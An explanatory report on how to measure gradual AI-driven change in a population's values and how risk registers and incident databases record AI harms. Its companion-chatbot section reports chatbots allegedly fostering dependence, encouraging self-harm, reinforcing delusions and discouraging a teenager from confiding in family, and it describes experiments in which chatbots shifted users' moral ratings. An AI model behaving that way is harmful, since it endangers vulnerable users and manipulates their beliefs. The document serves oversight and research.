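# Measuring AI-driven value change in populations for risk registers and incident databases

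## Values, population change and the two kinds of record

Population-level value change is a lasting change in what a large group of people treat as important, such as how much weight a country's adults give to obedience, tolerance, tradition or personal success. Such changes long predate computers, but hundreds of millions of people now use AI systems every week to get advice, to write and to choose what to watch. Those systems might be shifting many people's values in the same direction, by amounts too small for any one person to notice. Finding out whether they are requires measurement, and acting on the findings requires somewhere to record them. Governments, companies and volunteers already keep two kinds of record that might serve: risk registers, which list harms that could happen, and incident databases, which collect events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm.

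Three kinds of AI system could influence a population's values. Chatbots answer questions and discuss problems with people, and every answer emphasizes some considerations and omits others. Writing assistants suggest words as a person writes. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reviews earlier work in which people who wrote with an assistant biased toward one side of a debate later reported attitudes that leaned the same way. Recommender systems select the posts or videos each user sees, which may change what that user wants to see over time.

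### Value, attitude, preference, expressed opinion

Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, defines values as desirable goals that vary in importance, apply across situations and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Obedience is one of his examples, since it can matter at home, at work, in sport and in politics. A father who holds this value believes that children ought to obey, and would say much the same about employees and football players. Most people think well of both obedience and independence, so much of the difference between people lies in how they rank them, and that ranking guides what they do when the two conflict.

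The children's school has started taking break time away from pupils who answer back, and the father thinks this is a bad rule. His opinion is an attitude, an evaluation of one particular thing. Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021), in *Attitudes and Values*, describe attitudes as likes and dislikes toward anything a person can evaluate, from a mosquito to capitalism. The father may believe in obedience and still dislike the rule because he thinks that children need to run around, or that teaching obedience is a parent's job. People who share a value often associate it with different situations. Hanel and colleagues report that when researchers asked people in Brazil, India and the UK to think of situations where equality matters, some thought of treating all children alike, others of equal pay for women and men, and others of ending racism.

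Schwartz considers it hazardous to infer people's values from their answers to opinion questions, because people with different values can give the same answer. A person who picks freedom of speech as the country's most important goal is probably tolerant of others, but could belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears government control.

That evening a video app offers the father a clip by a strict parenting coach and another of football highlights, and he taps the football. A preference is a ranking of options, here one video above another, and researchers often infer it from what a person chooses. We can learn little about his view of obedience from this choice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, also distinguishes "shallow preferences" that operate only in specific instances from the deeper principles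 it calls values.

Later he posts about the break-time rule in the parents' online group. He softens his criticism because the head teacher reads the group, and he lets a writing assistant tidy the wording. The post is an expressed opinion, which is what a person says or writes and may differ from the opinion the person holds. The two can differ widely when software does the writing. Sharma and colleagues found users who sent messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and made remarks such as "it wasn't me".

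An AI system could therefore change the father's post without changing his mind about the rule, or change his mind about the rule without changing his belief in obedience. Published work does not always distinguish these changes. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral particular acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, before and after discussing them with a chatbot. The title refers to values, but ratings of single acts are attitudes by the definitions used here, and a change in them may or may not extend to the underlying principle.

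### How a population can change

Suppose a survey asks thousands of adults to rate the importance of obedience in children from 1 to 6. The average answer is 3.5. The half with a university degree average 3.4, and the half without one average 3.6. Opinions differ a good deal within each half.

The standard deviation (SD) measures how much people's answers differ. It is calculated by squaring each person's distance from the average, averaging the squares and taking the square root. In this invented population, the SD is 1.20 points. When answers follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people lie within one SD of the average.

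From that starting point, the population can change in three ways, and the table shows an example of each. Everyone can drift in the same direction, which moves the average (here, everyone's underlying view falls by a tenth of a point). Everyone can drift toward the average, which shrinks the spread (here, everyone moves 5% of the way). Or the two halves can drift apart (here, each half moves a tenth of a point away from the other).

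| | Average | SD | Gap between the halves | Movement of a person who starts at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3.50 | 1.20 | 0.20 | none |
| The average moves | 3.40 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| The spread shrinks | 3.50 | 1.14 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| The halves separate | 3.50 | 1.21 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

None of these people would notice a change. The questionnaire takes only whole numbers, and someone who answers 4 this year may well answer 5 next year for no lasting reason. A researcher who compared only the averages of two very large samples could detect the drift, but would miss both the shrinking spread and the separating halves. Even the SD barely changes with the separation, although the gap has doubled, so to find it a researcher has to think of comparing people with and without degrees. Separation is also the hardest of these changes to define. In *Understanding Polarization*, Bramson,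 Grim and colleagues distinguish nine phenomena that could be called polarization.

Experiments with chatbots suggest that values could shift in more than one pattern. Teng and colleagues instructed their chatbot to argue for leniency if a person rated an act above the midpoint of the nine-point scale, and for strictness if the rating was below it. Applied to a whole country, that rule would pull both ends toward the middle and might leave the average unchanged. Rahman and colleagues saw something closer to a shift in the average. They asked 200 US adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed not to recommend a decision, while the rest read a fixed AI-written text. On a values questionnaire immediately afterwards, those who had chatted leaned more toward personal interests, relative to social ones, than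 those who had only read. They moved in a common direction, but the researchers detected no convergence on a common ranking of values.

Researchers also use the SD as a unit for the size of a change, so that they can compare questionnaires with different scales. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the ChatGPT group moved 0.429 points further than the readers. The SD at the start was 0.837 points, so this was a shift of 0.51 SD. The Claude and Gemini groups moved by 0.46 and 0.37 SD.

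Anyone comparing two studies needs to check which standard deviation (SD) was used as the divisor in each. Among the 47 people who completed the study by Teng and colleagues, ratings of the acts that the chatbot argued were less bad fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation. Dividing by the SD at the start gives a fall of about 0.73 SD, but the published figure is 0.83, which implies a smaller divisor. If the spread of ratings shrinks between surveys, the SD shrinks too, and the same change in ratings looks larger in later surveys. Using the SD from the first survey throughout avoids this.

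Shifts in a whole population would probably be far smaller than half an SD, but small shifts can matter at the extremes of the distribution. If a bell curve moves up by a tenth of an SD, the share of people more than two SDs above the old average rises from 2.3% to 2.9%. In a country with 50 million adults, that is about 300,000 more people with what used to be an extreme view.

### Why people disagree about how serious this is

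Teng and colleagues argue that because billions of people turn to chatbots for guidance, even subtle effects can accumulate into large changes. Sharma and colleagues make a related point about rare events. The most common severe problem in their sample, a conversation with the potential to distort the user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But an estimated 900 million people use ChatGPT every week. If each had one conversation a week, a rate just below one in 1,000 would mean close to 900,000 such conversations. Sharma and colleagues also expect repeated instances to compound over a person's life, because people who act on distorted judgments end up in circumstances that reflect those judgments.

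Small influences add up only if they last and point the same way, since opposing ones cancel out in the average. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, chatbots from three competing companies moved people in nearly the same direction. But when people did the next task without a chatbot, their difference from the readers had shrunk to near zero. The effect Teng and colleagues measured was still present two weeks later, but their chatbot had instructions to persuade, and a neutral chatbot in the same study had no effect. Neither experiment shows an ordinary chatbot producing a lasting shift in a common direction.

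Sceptics doubt that adults' values change much. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) describes one such view, the settled dispositions model, in which a person's answers vary around a fixed baseline and return to it. Hanel and colleagues cite researchers who hold that nobody can deliberately change values across a society, and others who dispute this. They note that the 2008 financial crisis made young Europeans put more weight on conservation values, which include security and tradition. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) also allows for lasting change after major transitions in adult life.

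Whether daily AI use changes adults' values depends largely on which of these cases it resembles. Ten years of asking a chatbot for advice is not much like either a ten-minute experiment or a financial crisis, and no one has had ten years of it yet. If the sceptics are right about adults, the people to watch are those who grow up with these systems. A population's values can change by replacement, as older people die and younger people with different values take their place, even if no adult's values change.

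### Risk registers and incident databases

A risk register is a maintained list of things that could go wrong. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it in its glossary entry *Risk Register* as a central record of current risks for a given scope or organization. Managers in companies and public agencies use registers to compare risks, decide where to spend money and see who is responsible. The template in NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) has a row for each risk, with a short description of the scenario, its estimated likelihood and impact, a planned response and its cost, a named owner and a current status.

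Some governments keep a risk register for the whole country. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version of the state's own security risk assessment, meant for emergency planners, businesses and voluntary groups. It has 95 entries. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that officials score each entry on two five-step scales, one for likelihood, from under 0.2% to over 25%, and one for impact, from minor to catastrophic. The likelihood covers the next five years for most risks, but only two years for malicious acts, which can change faster. The register rates a pandemic from an unknown pathogen as 5–25% likely, with a catastrophic impact.

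Those scores suit acute risks such as floods and terrorist attacks, which start suddenly and then end. The guide separates these from chronic risks, which "gradually erode the economy, security, or way of life" over many years, and gives the evolving impact of artificial intelligence as an example. Officials assess chronic risks by a different method, and the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 of them. A slow drift in a population's values would fit better there than among acute risks, because it doesn't happen on a particular day.

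An incident database records events that have already happened. The best-known one for AI is the AI Incident Database, a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative. It collects reports of events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm, such as a self-driving car killing a pedestrian or facial recognition leading police to arrest an innocent person. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide what to admit, but a few people do most of the work. The lead editor, Daniel Atherton, has contributed 902 incidents, compared with 156 from all anonymous contributors combined.

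The database is meant to help developers and researchers learn from failures so that they do not repeat them. Its founders borrowed from aviation and computer security, which have done this for decades. According to the Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, one model was a public catalogue of more than 141,000 security flaws, which gives each flaw a number so that everyone can refer to it in the same way.

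The OECD, an organization of 38 mostly wealthy countries, runs another database based on news reports. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* also covers hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm but have not done so. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, introduced a similar category at the AI Incident Database for alleged harms that have yet to occur or be detected. Databases can therefore include some possible future harms, but their entries still begin with a report that somebody has published or submitted, whereas an entry in a risk register can begin with an estimate that an official is willing to defend.

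## Why incident databases record companion-chatbot harms as single cases

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024. He had spent months talking to a character on Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented or imitated personalities, and his mother sued the company that October. The AI Incident Database files the lawsuit and the press coverage, 38 documents in all, under one incident number, 826, titled *Character.ai Chatbot Allegedly Influenced Teen User Toward Suicide*. Millions of other people use companion chatbots for friendship, romance or emotional support. The Setzer entry shows how the database's rules and what people publish affect whether it could also record a slow change across all these users.

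### From a news story to a numbered incident

Editors follow the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), now in its second version. A submitter enters a source document, usually a news article or court filing, with its title, author, date and text. Editors call this document a report and treat it as evidence. They then check whether a specific event happened, whether they can identify an AI system, whether the system helped cause the event, whether someone suffered harm or narrowly escaped it, and whether the evidence is adequate.

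The editors use a but-for test for causation, asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. An allegation is enough, because they do not rule on whether allegations are true. The Setzer lawsuit supplied everything they needed: a person, a date, a product and a claim that the product had contributed to the death.

An accepted event gets an incident number, a cautiously worded title, a description of about 500 characters, a date, and lists of the developers, systems and harmed parties. Editors add later documents about the same event to the existing entry. When Google and Character.AI disclosed in January 2026 that they had settled with Setzer's family, an editor added a note and more articles to entry 826 instead of opening a new one.

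This grouping keeps one death from appearing as 38 deaths, but it can also obscure wider reporting. One of the 38 documents is a *Washington Post* article about apps that offer AI companions to millions of people. In the database, the article serves as further evidence about Setzer, and the entry's date, description and list of harmed parties concern only him.

The last step is classification. Software put the Setzer case in the category "overreliance and unsafe use", from an MIT list of AI risks. Annotators have examined some other entries more closely, using a harm taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that 214 of more than 750 incidents had CSET classifications.

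CSET separates tangible harm, which requires an observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, which usually cannot be observed directly and often depends on social norms. A suicide is a tangible harm, while a fall in tolerance among teenagers would be intangible, if it counted as a harm at all. Paeth and colleagues concede that it is hard to know whether an intangible harm definitely occurred or only could have. Annotators for the AI Incident Database also record whether the technology can be directly and clearly linked to the bad outcome.

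MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* builds on the CSET harm types to score the severity of incidents from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), so a harm that never becomes an incident gets no score.

### Why the editors called their definition "eventy"

The database defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and involves an AI system. McGregor and colleagues called the definition "eventy" in 2022, because a risk has to turn into a harm before it qualifies. By then the database had a backlog of reports that did not meet the definition. One was a news story about a Chinese AI "prosecutor" that had yet to harm anyone. Another was a warning that AI and deepfakes bring new risks to internet relationships, and the editors objected that it lacked a specific example.

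The AI Incident Database's focus on single events goes back to the project's beginnings. *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), a set of the database's workshop slides, recounts how the founders looked for a name in 2018. "Accidents" and "failures" left out intended harms, and "hazards", "threats" and "vulnerabilities" were "not event-y".

McGregor and colleagues created a category called "issues" for harms yet to occur or be detected because of the backlog. Anyone can search the issue reports, but they do not get an incident number. The editors also introduced the variant, a separate event that involves the same AI system as a known incident, with similar causes and harm. They expected generative AI to produce far more incidents than they could write up individually. A variant can be listed under the first case of its kind and does not need outside press coverage.

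The best-known deaths linked to Character.AI and ChatGPT each have their own incident number. Editors could in principle list similar cases as variants of one chatbot death, but Atherton and McGregor let them open a separate incident when grouping would hide distinct people, places or institutional responses.

### Four editing problems

Paeth and colleagues, who include the database's lead editor and its founder, reviewed the incidents hardest to fit into the database and found four recurring problems, all of which companion chatbots raise.

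The timing of a harm can be unclear. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when the algorithm entered the process, and the harm continued long after the accusations, since many children went into foster care. The Setzer entry has a milder version of the problem. According to the lawsuit, Setzer's mental health began to decline in April 2023, when he started using Character.AI, but the date field holds only the day he died, ten months later.

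A system with millions of users can fail many of them in nearly the same way, even if the failure is rare. Recording every instance would fill an incident database with near-duplicates, but a few examples would give little idea of how often the failure occurs.

Aggregate harm may be spread across thousands of people and be "potentially unobservable at the individual level". Small drifts in values, like those in the previous section's invented survey, fit this description.

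Editors can't get some facts that others have, such as chat logs held only by the company and the family. Other facts can't be known by anyone. Nobody can observe what Setzer would have done without the chatbot, so even a law that forced companies to hand over everything would leave the causal question partly open. Paeth and colleagues think incidents should be recorded anyway, since people in aviation and computer security do so despite similar doubts. They suggest labelling each fact as known or potential, as editors already do in another of the database's taxonomies.

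### What the companion-chatbot entries record

The AI Incident Database's *Character.ai* and *ChatGPT users* pages list most of the entries below. ChatGPT is a general-purpose product, but the ChatGPT cases here involve people who confided in it or became absorbed in conversations with it.

| Incident | Date in the entry | Harmed party | Allegation | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1209 | Nov 2023 | 13-year-old girl, Colorado | A Character.AI bot fostered dependence and gave no effective crisis help before her suicide | 3 |
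| 826 | Feb 2024 | Sewell Setzer III, 14, Florida | Seemingly romantic conversations deepened his dependence and worsened his mental health before his suicide | 38 |
| 863 | Dec 2024 | 17-year-old boy, Texas, and his family | Character.AI bots encouraged self-harm and opposition to his parents | 3 |
| 951 | Feb 2025 | Includes the Texas boy | Character.AI bots posed as licensed therapists | 2 |
| 975 | Mar 2025 | Teenagers and vulnerable users | At least 10,000 bots promoted eating disorders, self-harm or the sexualization of minors | 1 |
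| 1192 | Apr 2025 | Adam Raine, 16, California | ChatGPT validated suicidal behavior and at times discouraged him from telling his family | 9 |
| 1106 | June 2025 | Several named people; ChatGPT and Copilot users | Chatbots reinforced delusions, leading to arrests and psychiatric commitments | 4 |
| 1253 | Oct 2025 | ChatGPT users | Hundreds of thousands show signs of crisis or dependence each week | 4 |
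| 1783 | Apr 2026 | 15-year-old boy, Lebanon | ChatGPT reinforced suicidal thinking and failed to intervene | 6 |

The AI Incident Database's entry *ChatGPT Allegedly Reinforced Delusions Before Greenwich, Connecticut Murder-Suicide* concerns an 83-year-old woman and her 56-year-old son. A second entry concerns a web developer in Montreal, and a third concerns a North Carolina student who used Google's Gemini on a school laptop.

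Counting the entries would not give the number of victims. Entry 951 describes a 14-year-old who died in Florida and a 17-year-old in Texas who allegedly became violent toward his parents. They appear to be the boys in entries 826 and 863, so a simple count would include them twice. Entry 975 records the number of chatbots but not how many people talked to them.

One of the two entries that cover more than a single case is the AI Incident Database's *Chatbots Allegedly Reinforced Delusional Thinking in Several Reported Users* (number 1106), which groups events from March to June 2025. It is still a collection of individuals, several of them named.

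Incident 1253 in the AI Incident Database, *Large-Scale Mental Health Crises Allegedly Associated with ChatGPT Interactions*, does cover users as a group. Its main source is OpenAI's estimate of how many people show signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thinking or emotional dependence in a typical week. The description puts the total in the hundreds of thousands, which is too low. A news report in the same database gives about 1.2 million users a week who may be expressing suicidal thoughts, and another 1.2 million who may be emotionally reliant on ChatGPT.

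OpenAI estimated how many users showed signs of trouble, not how many would have been better off without ChatGPT, so even this entry does not show that ChatGPT harmed 2.4 million people. Any group of several hundred million will include many people in distress, and some will mention it to a chatbot. The allegation that ChatGPT made things worse comes from families and from press reports of individual cases. None of the entries in the table records an allegation that users' values changed.

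### Are the rules or the sources the obstacle?

Incident databases can record cumulative harm, according to Paeth and colleagues. They write that the AI Incident Database indexes a case when a system seems to have harmed society, even if no individual victim can be identified. Their example is Incident 348, *YouTube Recommendation Reportedly Pushed Election Fraud Content to Skeptics Disproportionately*.

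That entry rests partly on a study by Bisbee, Brown and colleagues, who recruited 361 YouTube users in late 2020 and recorded which videos the site recommended to them. The participants were a convenience sample, chosen because they were easy to recruit rather than at random. Those who doubted the election's legitimacy received an average of 12 recommendations for videos about election fraud, compared with 4 for less sceptical participants, according to *YouTube More Likely to Direct Election Fraud Videos to Users Already Skeptical* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics.

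The entry lists a class of people as the harmed party and names no individual victim. The AI Incident Database's *YouTube users skeptical of US election results* page lists that class alongside people and companies. Other entries also treat a class as the harmed party. The AI Incident Database's *YouTube’s Recommendation Algorithm Allegedly Promoted Climate Misinformation Content* relies on an advocacy group's claim that recommendations drove people toward climate denial. Incident 873, on the AI Incident Database's *Emotionally vulnerable individuals* page, is an allegation that YouTube amplified eating-disorder content to adolescent girls.

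Editors have accepted harms to groups, but Incident 348 is weaker evidence than it looks for recording a change in values. Bisbee and colleagues compared what YouTube showed people, and the people who saw more fraud videos were already sceptical. Paeth and colleagues say it is unclear whether those users were directly harmed. They see a danger to society, provided one counts polarized political discussion as a harm in itself.

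A similar entry would also be harder to justify under the current manual. Atherton and McGregor direct editors to file aggregate studies as issues when the studies "report a pattern but do not identify event-level cases", and to do the same with statistical disparities that have no identifiable events. Under a strict reading, Incident 348 would probably become an issue, unless an editor regarded YouTube's recommendations during those weeks as one bounded episode. The weekly estimates behind Incident 1253 would not qualify as an incident on their own, though the hospitalizations and deaths reported with them might. The manual allows exceptions and recognizes harm to a "social system" and to "epistemic integrity", meaning people's ability to know and verify things.

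Suppose researchers published a careful study showing that companion chatbots had made a million users slightly less tolerant. Editors could accept the study, but by default they would label it an "issue", meaning a harm that has not yet occurred or been detected. The label would fit badly because the researchers would have detected the harm.

For now, though, the lack of sources is a bigger obstacle than the rules. When OpenAI published figures on a whole group in 2025, an editor managed to turn them into an entry. The companion-chatbot entries cite no comparable source on values. If such studies appear, the rules will matter more.

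### Broader definitions, and reports required by law

The OECD's 2024 definition leaves more room for gradual harm. It covers an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and the listed harms include injury to the health of groups and harm to communities. Changes in values are not listed, so someone would have to argue that such a change damaged a community or violated people's rights. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026) treats a planned but unreleased feature as a hazard, meaning a possible future harm, citing the risk of unhealthy emotional attachment.

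The OECD's monitor uses software to apply these definitions to news articles, and it accepts patterns as incidents fairly easily. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (2025) treats press coverage of multiple patients as one incident. The OECD's *ChatGPT-Induced Religious Psychosis Sparks Mental Health Concerns* (2025) comes closest to recording a change in what people believe. It cites Reddit posts and a *Rolling Stone* feature about heavy users who became convinced that ChatGPT was divine or had awakened them as prophets. These are extreme cases rather than a general drift in beliefs, but the harmed party is a group.

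Because the OECD's monitor depends on news coverage, it can list the same death more than once. Adam Raine's death appears in *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025) and again eight months later in *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026), after his mother campaigned for new legislation. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for him.

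In February 2025 the OECD also published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing AI incidents consistently across countries. The OECD has been developing a public submission process based on the framework, and intends to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to the monitor. These changes would reduce the reliance on journalists, but somebody would still have to notice a harm and report it.

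The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" more narrowly, because the term triggers a legal duty to report. It covers death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A death like Setzer's could meet that definition, but a slight fall in tolerance across a million users almost certainly would not. Providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general-purpose models must report, but the Act does not list companion chatbots as high-risk. The Act still goes further than most countries' laws. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that only the EU and China had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025.

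California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, collects totals instead of individual cases. As enacted in October 2025, it requires operators to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to a crisis service and to describe their procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts. The reports may not contain personal information. They go to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data.

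These would be some of the first regular figures on companion chatbots that do not come from news reports of a tragedy. They cover only suicide risk, and they will be hard to interpret because a rise in referrals could mean that more users are in crisis, that the company has become better at spotting them, or that the service has grown. The law limits the reports to the listed items, which do not include the number of users.

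### What a lawsuit supplies

When a family sues over a companion chatbot, the incident database's editors receive a named victim, a date, a causal claim and press coverage at about the same time. Entries that lack one of these show which of them the database does not require.

An incident entry does not have to name the person harmed. The description of the Lebanese case leaves out the boy's name, and Atherton and McGregor tell editors to list a class of harmed people first and add individuals only when that helps. An entry does not need an exact date either. The manual gives editors a series of fallback dates, the last of which is the publication date of the main source, and entry 1253 uses the date on which OpenAI released its estimates.

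A causal claim is harder to avoid, though editors accept quite weak ones. They included the case of an Argentine teenager who allegedly discussed a planned school shooting with ChatGPT, while noting that public reporting does not establish what ChatGPT answered. For a group, applying the but-for test means estimating statistically whether fewer users would have been in crisis, or whether users would hold different values, if they had never used the chatbot. A complaint about one child cannot provide the data for that estimate, and journalists rarely have it.

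Every entry in the table has at least one published source, and publication depends heavily on what the press finds interesting. Setzer's death has 38 reports, while the estimates covering millions of ChatGPT users have 4. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyzed 962 incidents with 4,743 reports, an average of about five per incident, with a range of 1 to 58. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies and spectacular events. Slow changes in values are therefore probably underrepresented.

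### Fifty cases among how many users?

Even with a complete list of cases, researchers could not tell how dangerous a chatbot is, because the database does not record how many people use it. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to treat incident counts as safety rates without "a defensible exposure denominator", a sound figure for how many people were exposed to the system and could have been harmed.

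Imagine two companion chatbots, each with 50 recorded cases of some serious harm in one year. One has 1 million users and the other has 100 million. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 similar people would suffer this harm in a year anyway.

| | 1 million users | 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | 50 | 50 |
| Recorded cases per 100,000 users | 5 | 0.05 |
| Cases expected without the chatbot | 100 | 10,000 |
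| Increase, if the chatbot caused all 50 and nobody missed any | 50% | 0.5% |

On the assumptions in the last row, the smaller service raises its users' risk by 50%, which would be alarming and which a good study could detect. The larger service raises its users' risk by 0.5%. Its 50 victims matter just as much, but a user's added risk is 1 in 2 million, a hundred times lower than the 1 in 20,000 for the smaller service.

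Those assumptions are generous. Some of the 50 people might have come to harm without the chatbot, and the database will have missed other cases. Suppose it records one in ten of the cases caused by the smaller service, because journalists are watching that company closely, but only one in a thousand of those caused by the larger one. The true totals are then 500 and 50,000, and both services harm users at the same rate, 50 cases per 100,000. A researcher therefore needs to know the number of users, the usual rate of the harm and the share of cases recorded, none of which the entries supply.

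Hours of use, or the number of regular companion users, would also be more informative than the number of accounts. Someone who tried a companion app once has less exposure than someone who talks to it for three hours every night, and most ChatGPT users may not treat it as a companion at all.

Counting cases cannot measure a drift in values. If a million users each become very slightly less tolerant, the count is either zero or a million, depending on how a case is defined, and neither number describes the size of the change. Measuring the change requires the users' average tolerance and an estimate of what that average would have been if they had not used the chatbot.

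### The case for keeping databases to events

Incident databases may be right to keep excluding population trends, because a single event gives investigators something definite to examine. They can ask what the system did, who knew about it and which safeguard failed. Readers can check the sources, and the company can respond to a specific allegation. The AI Incident Database is modeled on aviation, where investigators examine one crash at a time and the whole industry learns from the result. According to the database, improvements to safety systems and training have cut deaths per passenger mile 81-fold since 1970.

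Trends are much harder to record as incidents than single cases are. Paeth and colleagues favor including societal harms but admit that these entries are perhaps the hardest to analyze and compare with others. If editors accepted every claim that AI is making people lonelier or more extreme, a handful of people would have to judge disputes that social scientists have not settled, and the well-documented cases would be harder to find. Atherton and McGregor also warn editors not to treat scale as a substitute for harm. Their example is a chatbot outage that annoys thousands of people, but the point also applies to a widespread, harmless change in opinion.

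The comparison with aviation is limited because crash investigators can examine the wreckage, while the AI database depends mostly on press reports. Richards and colleagues accept the criticism that these reports rarely contain enough detail for developers to avoid repeating a mistake. The database began asking companies for official responses, but only 5.8% of new incidents had one. Richards and colleagues instead value the database as a record of how companies, courts and the public react when AI causes harm, and discrete events also suit that purpose.

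Aviation also never relied on a single list. The 81-fold improvement is a rate, which could be calculated only because someone counted passenger miles as well as deaths. Wei and Heim examined nine safety-critical industries in the United States and found that eight had reporting systems beyond independent incident databases. Researchers have estimated that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife are reported. Nobody has a comparable figure for companion chatbots. An entry like Setzer's could stay as it is and still become more useful if it linked to a count of users and to repeated measurements of how they are doing, whether those were kept in a risk register or a new type of record.

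## Deciding what change to look for and against what baseline

Suppose a country's adults rate tolerance 0.3 points higher than they did fifteen years ago. AI could have caused the rise, or more tolerant young people could have replaced older people who died. Some readers will welcome the rise and others will not. Researchers can't settle all of this in advance, but before collecting data they can decide what to measure, what to compare it with, and how to keep the finding separate from opinions about it.

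### Five choices

The first choice is which values to measure. Many surveys start from Schwartz's theory, whose original form has ten basic values that he considers universal. Van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding value change*, points out that this theory can describe changes in the importance of existing values but not the emergence of new ones. A questionnaire built on it could not record, for example, a new and widespread belief that people owe loyalty to their chatbots.

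Researchers can find other changes to look for in Danaher and Sætra's catalogue of the ways technology changes morality. A technology can give people new options, make some decisions easier, create new kinds of relationship, shift expectations and power within existing relationships, or change how people see a situation. Chatbots make a second opinion on a moral problem very easy to get, so researchers might measure how much people value thinking for themselves. Companion chatbots offer a relationship that demands very little of the user, so researchers might also measure how patient people are with each other.

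The choice of population matters because an effect can be large among users but very small across a whole country. If one adult in ten regularly uses a companion chatbot, the average among those users moves by 0.2 SD, and non-users don't change, the national average moves by only 0.02 SD. Surveying only users avoids this dilution, but a product's users are not all the same people from year to year. If tolerant people sign up in larger numbers, the average user becomes more tolerant even if no one's views have changed.

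Researchers also need to decide how large a change would matter, since a big enough survey can detect trivial ones. A tenth of a standard deviation is one defensible threshold, because a shift of that size can noticeably increase the number of people at the extremes. The chatbot experiments described earlier were too small to detect such a shift reliably, since Teng and colleagues chose their sample size to find large effects and Rahman and colleagues chose theirs to find medium ones.

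How long to wait depends on the kind of change. The *value change* entry in the glossary of IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, covers everything from shifts between generations to changes within one person's life. Van de Poel cites Hofstede's view that cultural values normally take 50 to 100 years to change, but also later studies that measured faster movement. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, timing mattered even within a single half-hour session. The shift in the average had largely faded by the later of two questionnaires, but the spread shrank detectably only at that point, falling by 8% to 22% in the chatbot groups while it rose by 12% in the control group. A single measurement after the conversation would have missed one of these effects.

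The last choice is which direction of change to look for. Teng and colleagues' chatbot pushed ratings toward the middle of the nine-point scale from both ends. Ratings fell where it argued for leniency, but the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 among the 26 people it pushed toward strictness. Averaging everyone together would have hidden part of the effect, so the researchers analyzed the two directions separately.

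### Three possible baselines

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what an AI system should aim for when it can change what its user wants. The work is theoretical and uses invented examples, but it begins with a problem that survey researchers also face. Saying that a system influenced someone requires specifying a baseline for comparison.

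One possible baseline is people's values at the start. Another is the values they would have developed without the system. Carroll and colleagues define influence relative to this second baseline, and it also underlies the "natural preference shift" in research on recommenders. A third is the values people would endorse after careful reflection. The table applies all three baselines to invented cases.

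| | At the start | Fifteen years later | Expected without AI | Endorsed on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating of tolerance among adults (1–6) | 4.00 | 4.30 | 4.25 | 4.60 |
| Chatbot users who call a certain act wrong | 40% | 55% | 42% | 50% |
| Published articles that express a minority view | 10% | 4% | 9% | unclear |

Only the first row concerns a value. The second concerns an attitude and the third an expressed opinion.

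### A generation grows more tolerant

Tolerance has risen by 0.30 points since the start. The main advantage of using the starting point as the baseline is that measuring the change takes only two surveys.

Suppose a country's average rating rises by 0.30 points over fifteen years, during which a fifth of the adult population is replaced. Those who die had an average rating of 3.50, and the young adults who replace them average 4.75. This raises the national average by a fifth of the difference, or 0.25 points, even if nobody changes their mind. The remaining 0.05 points could be due to AI or anything else.

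This calculation assumes that the young would have averaged 4.75 even without AI. If they grew up with chatbots and recommender systems, some of their tolerance may be an effect of AI, and there may be few similar people their age who grew up without it to compare them with. The expected course is therefore hardest to estimate for the generation that AI may influence most.

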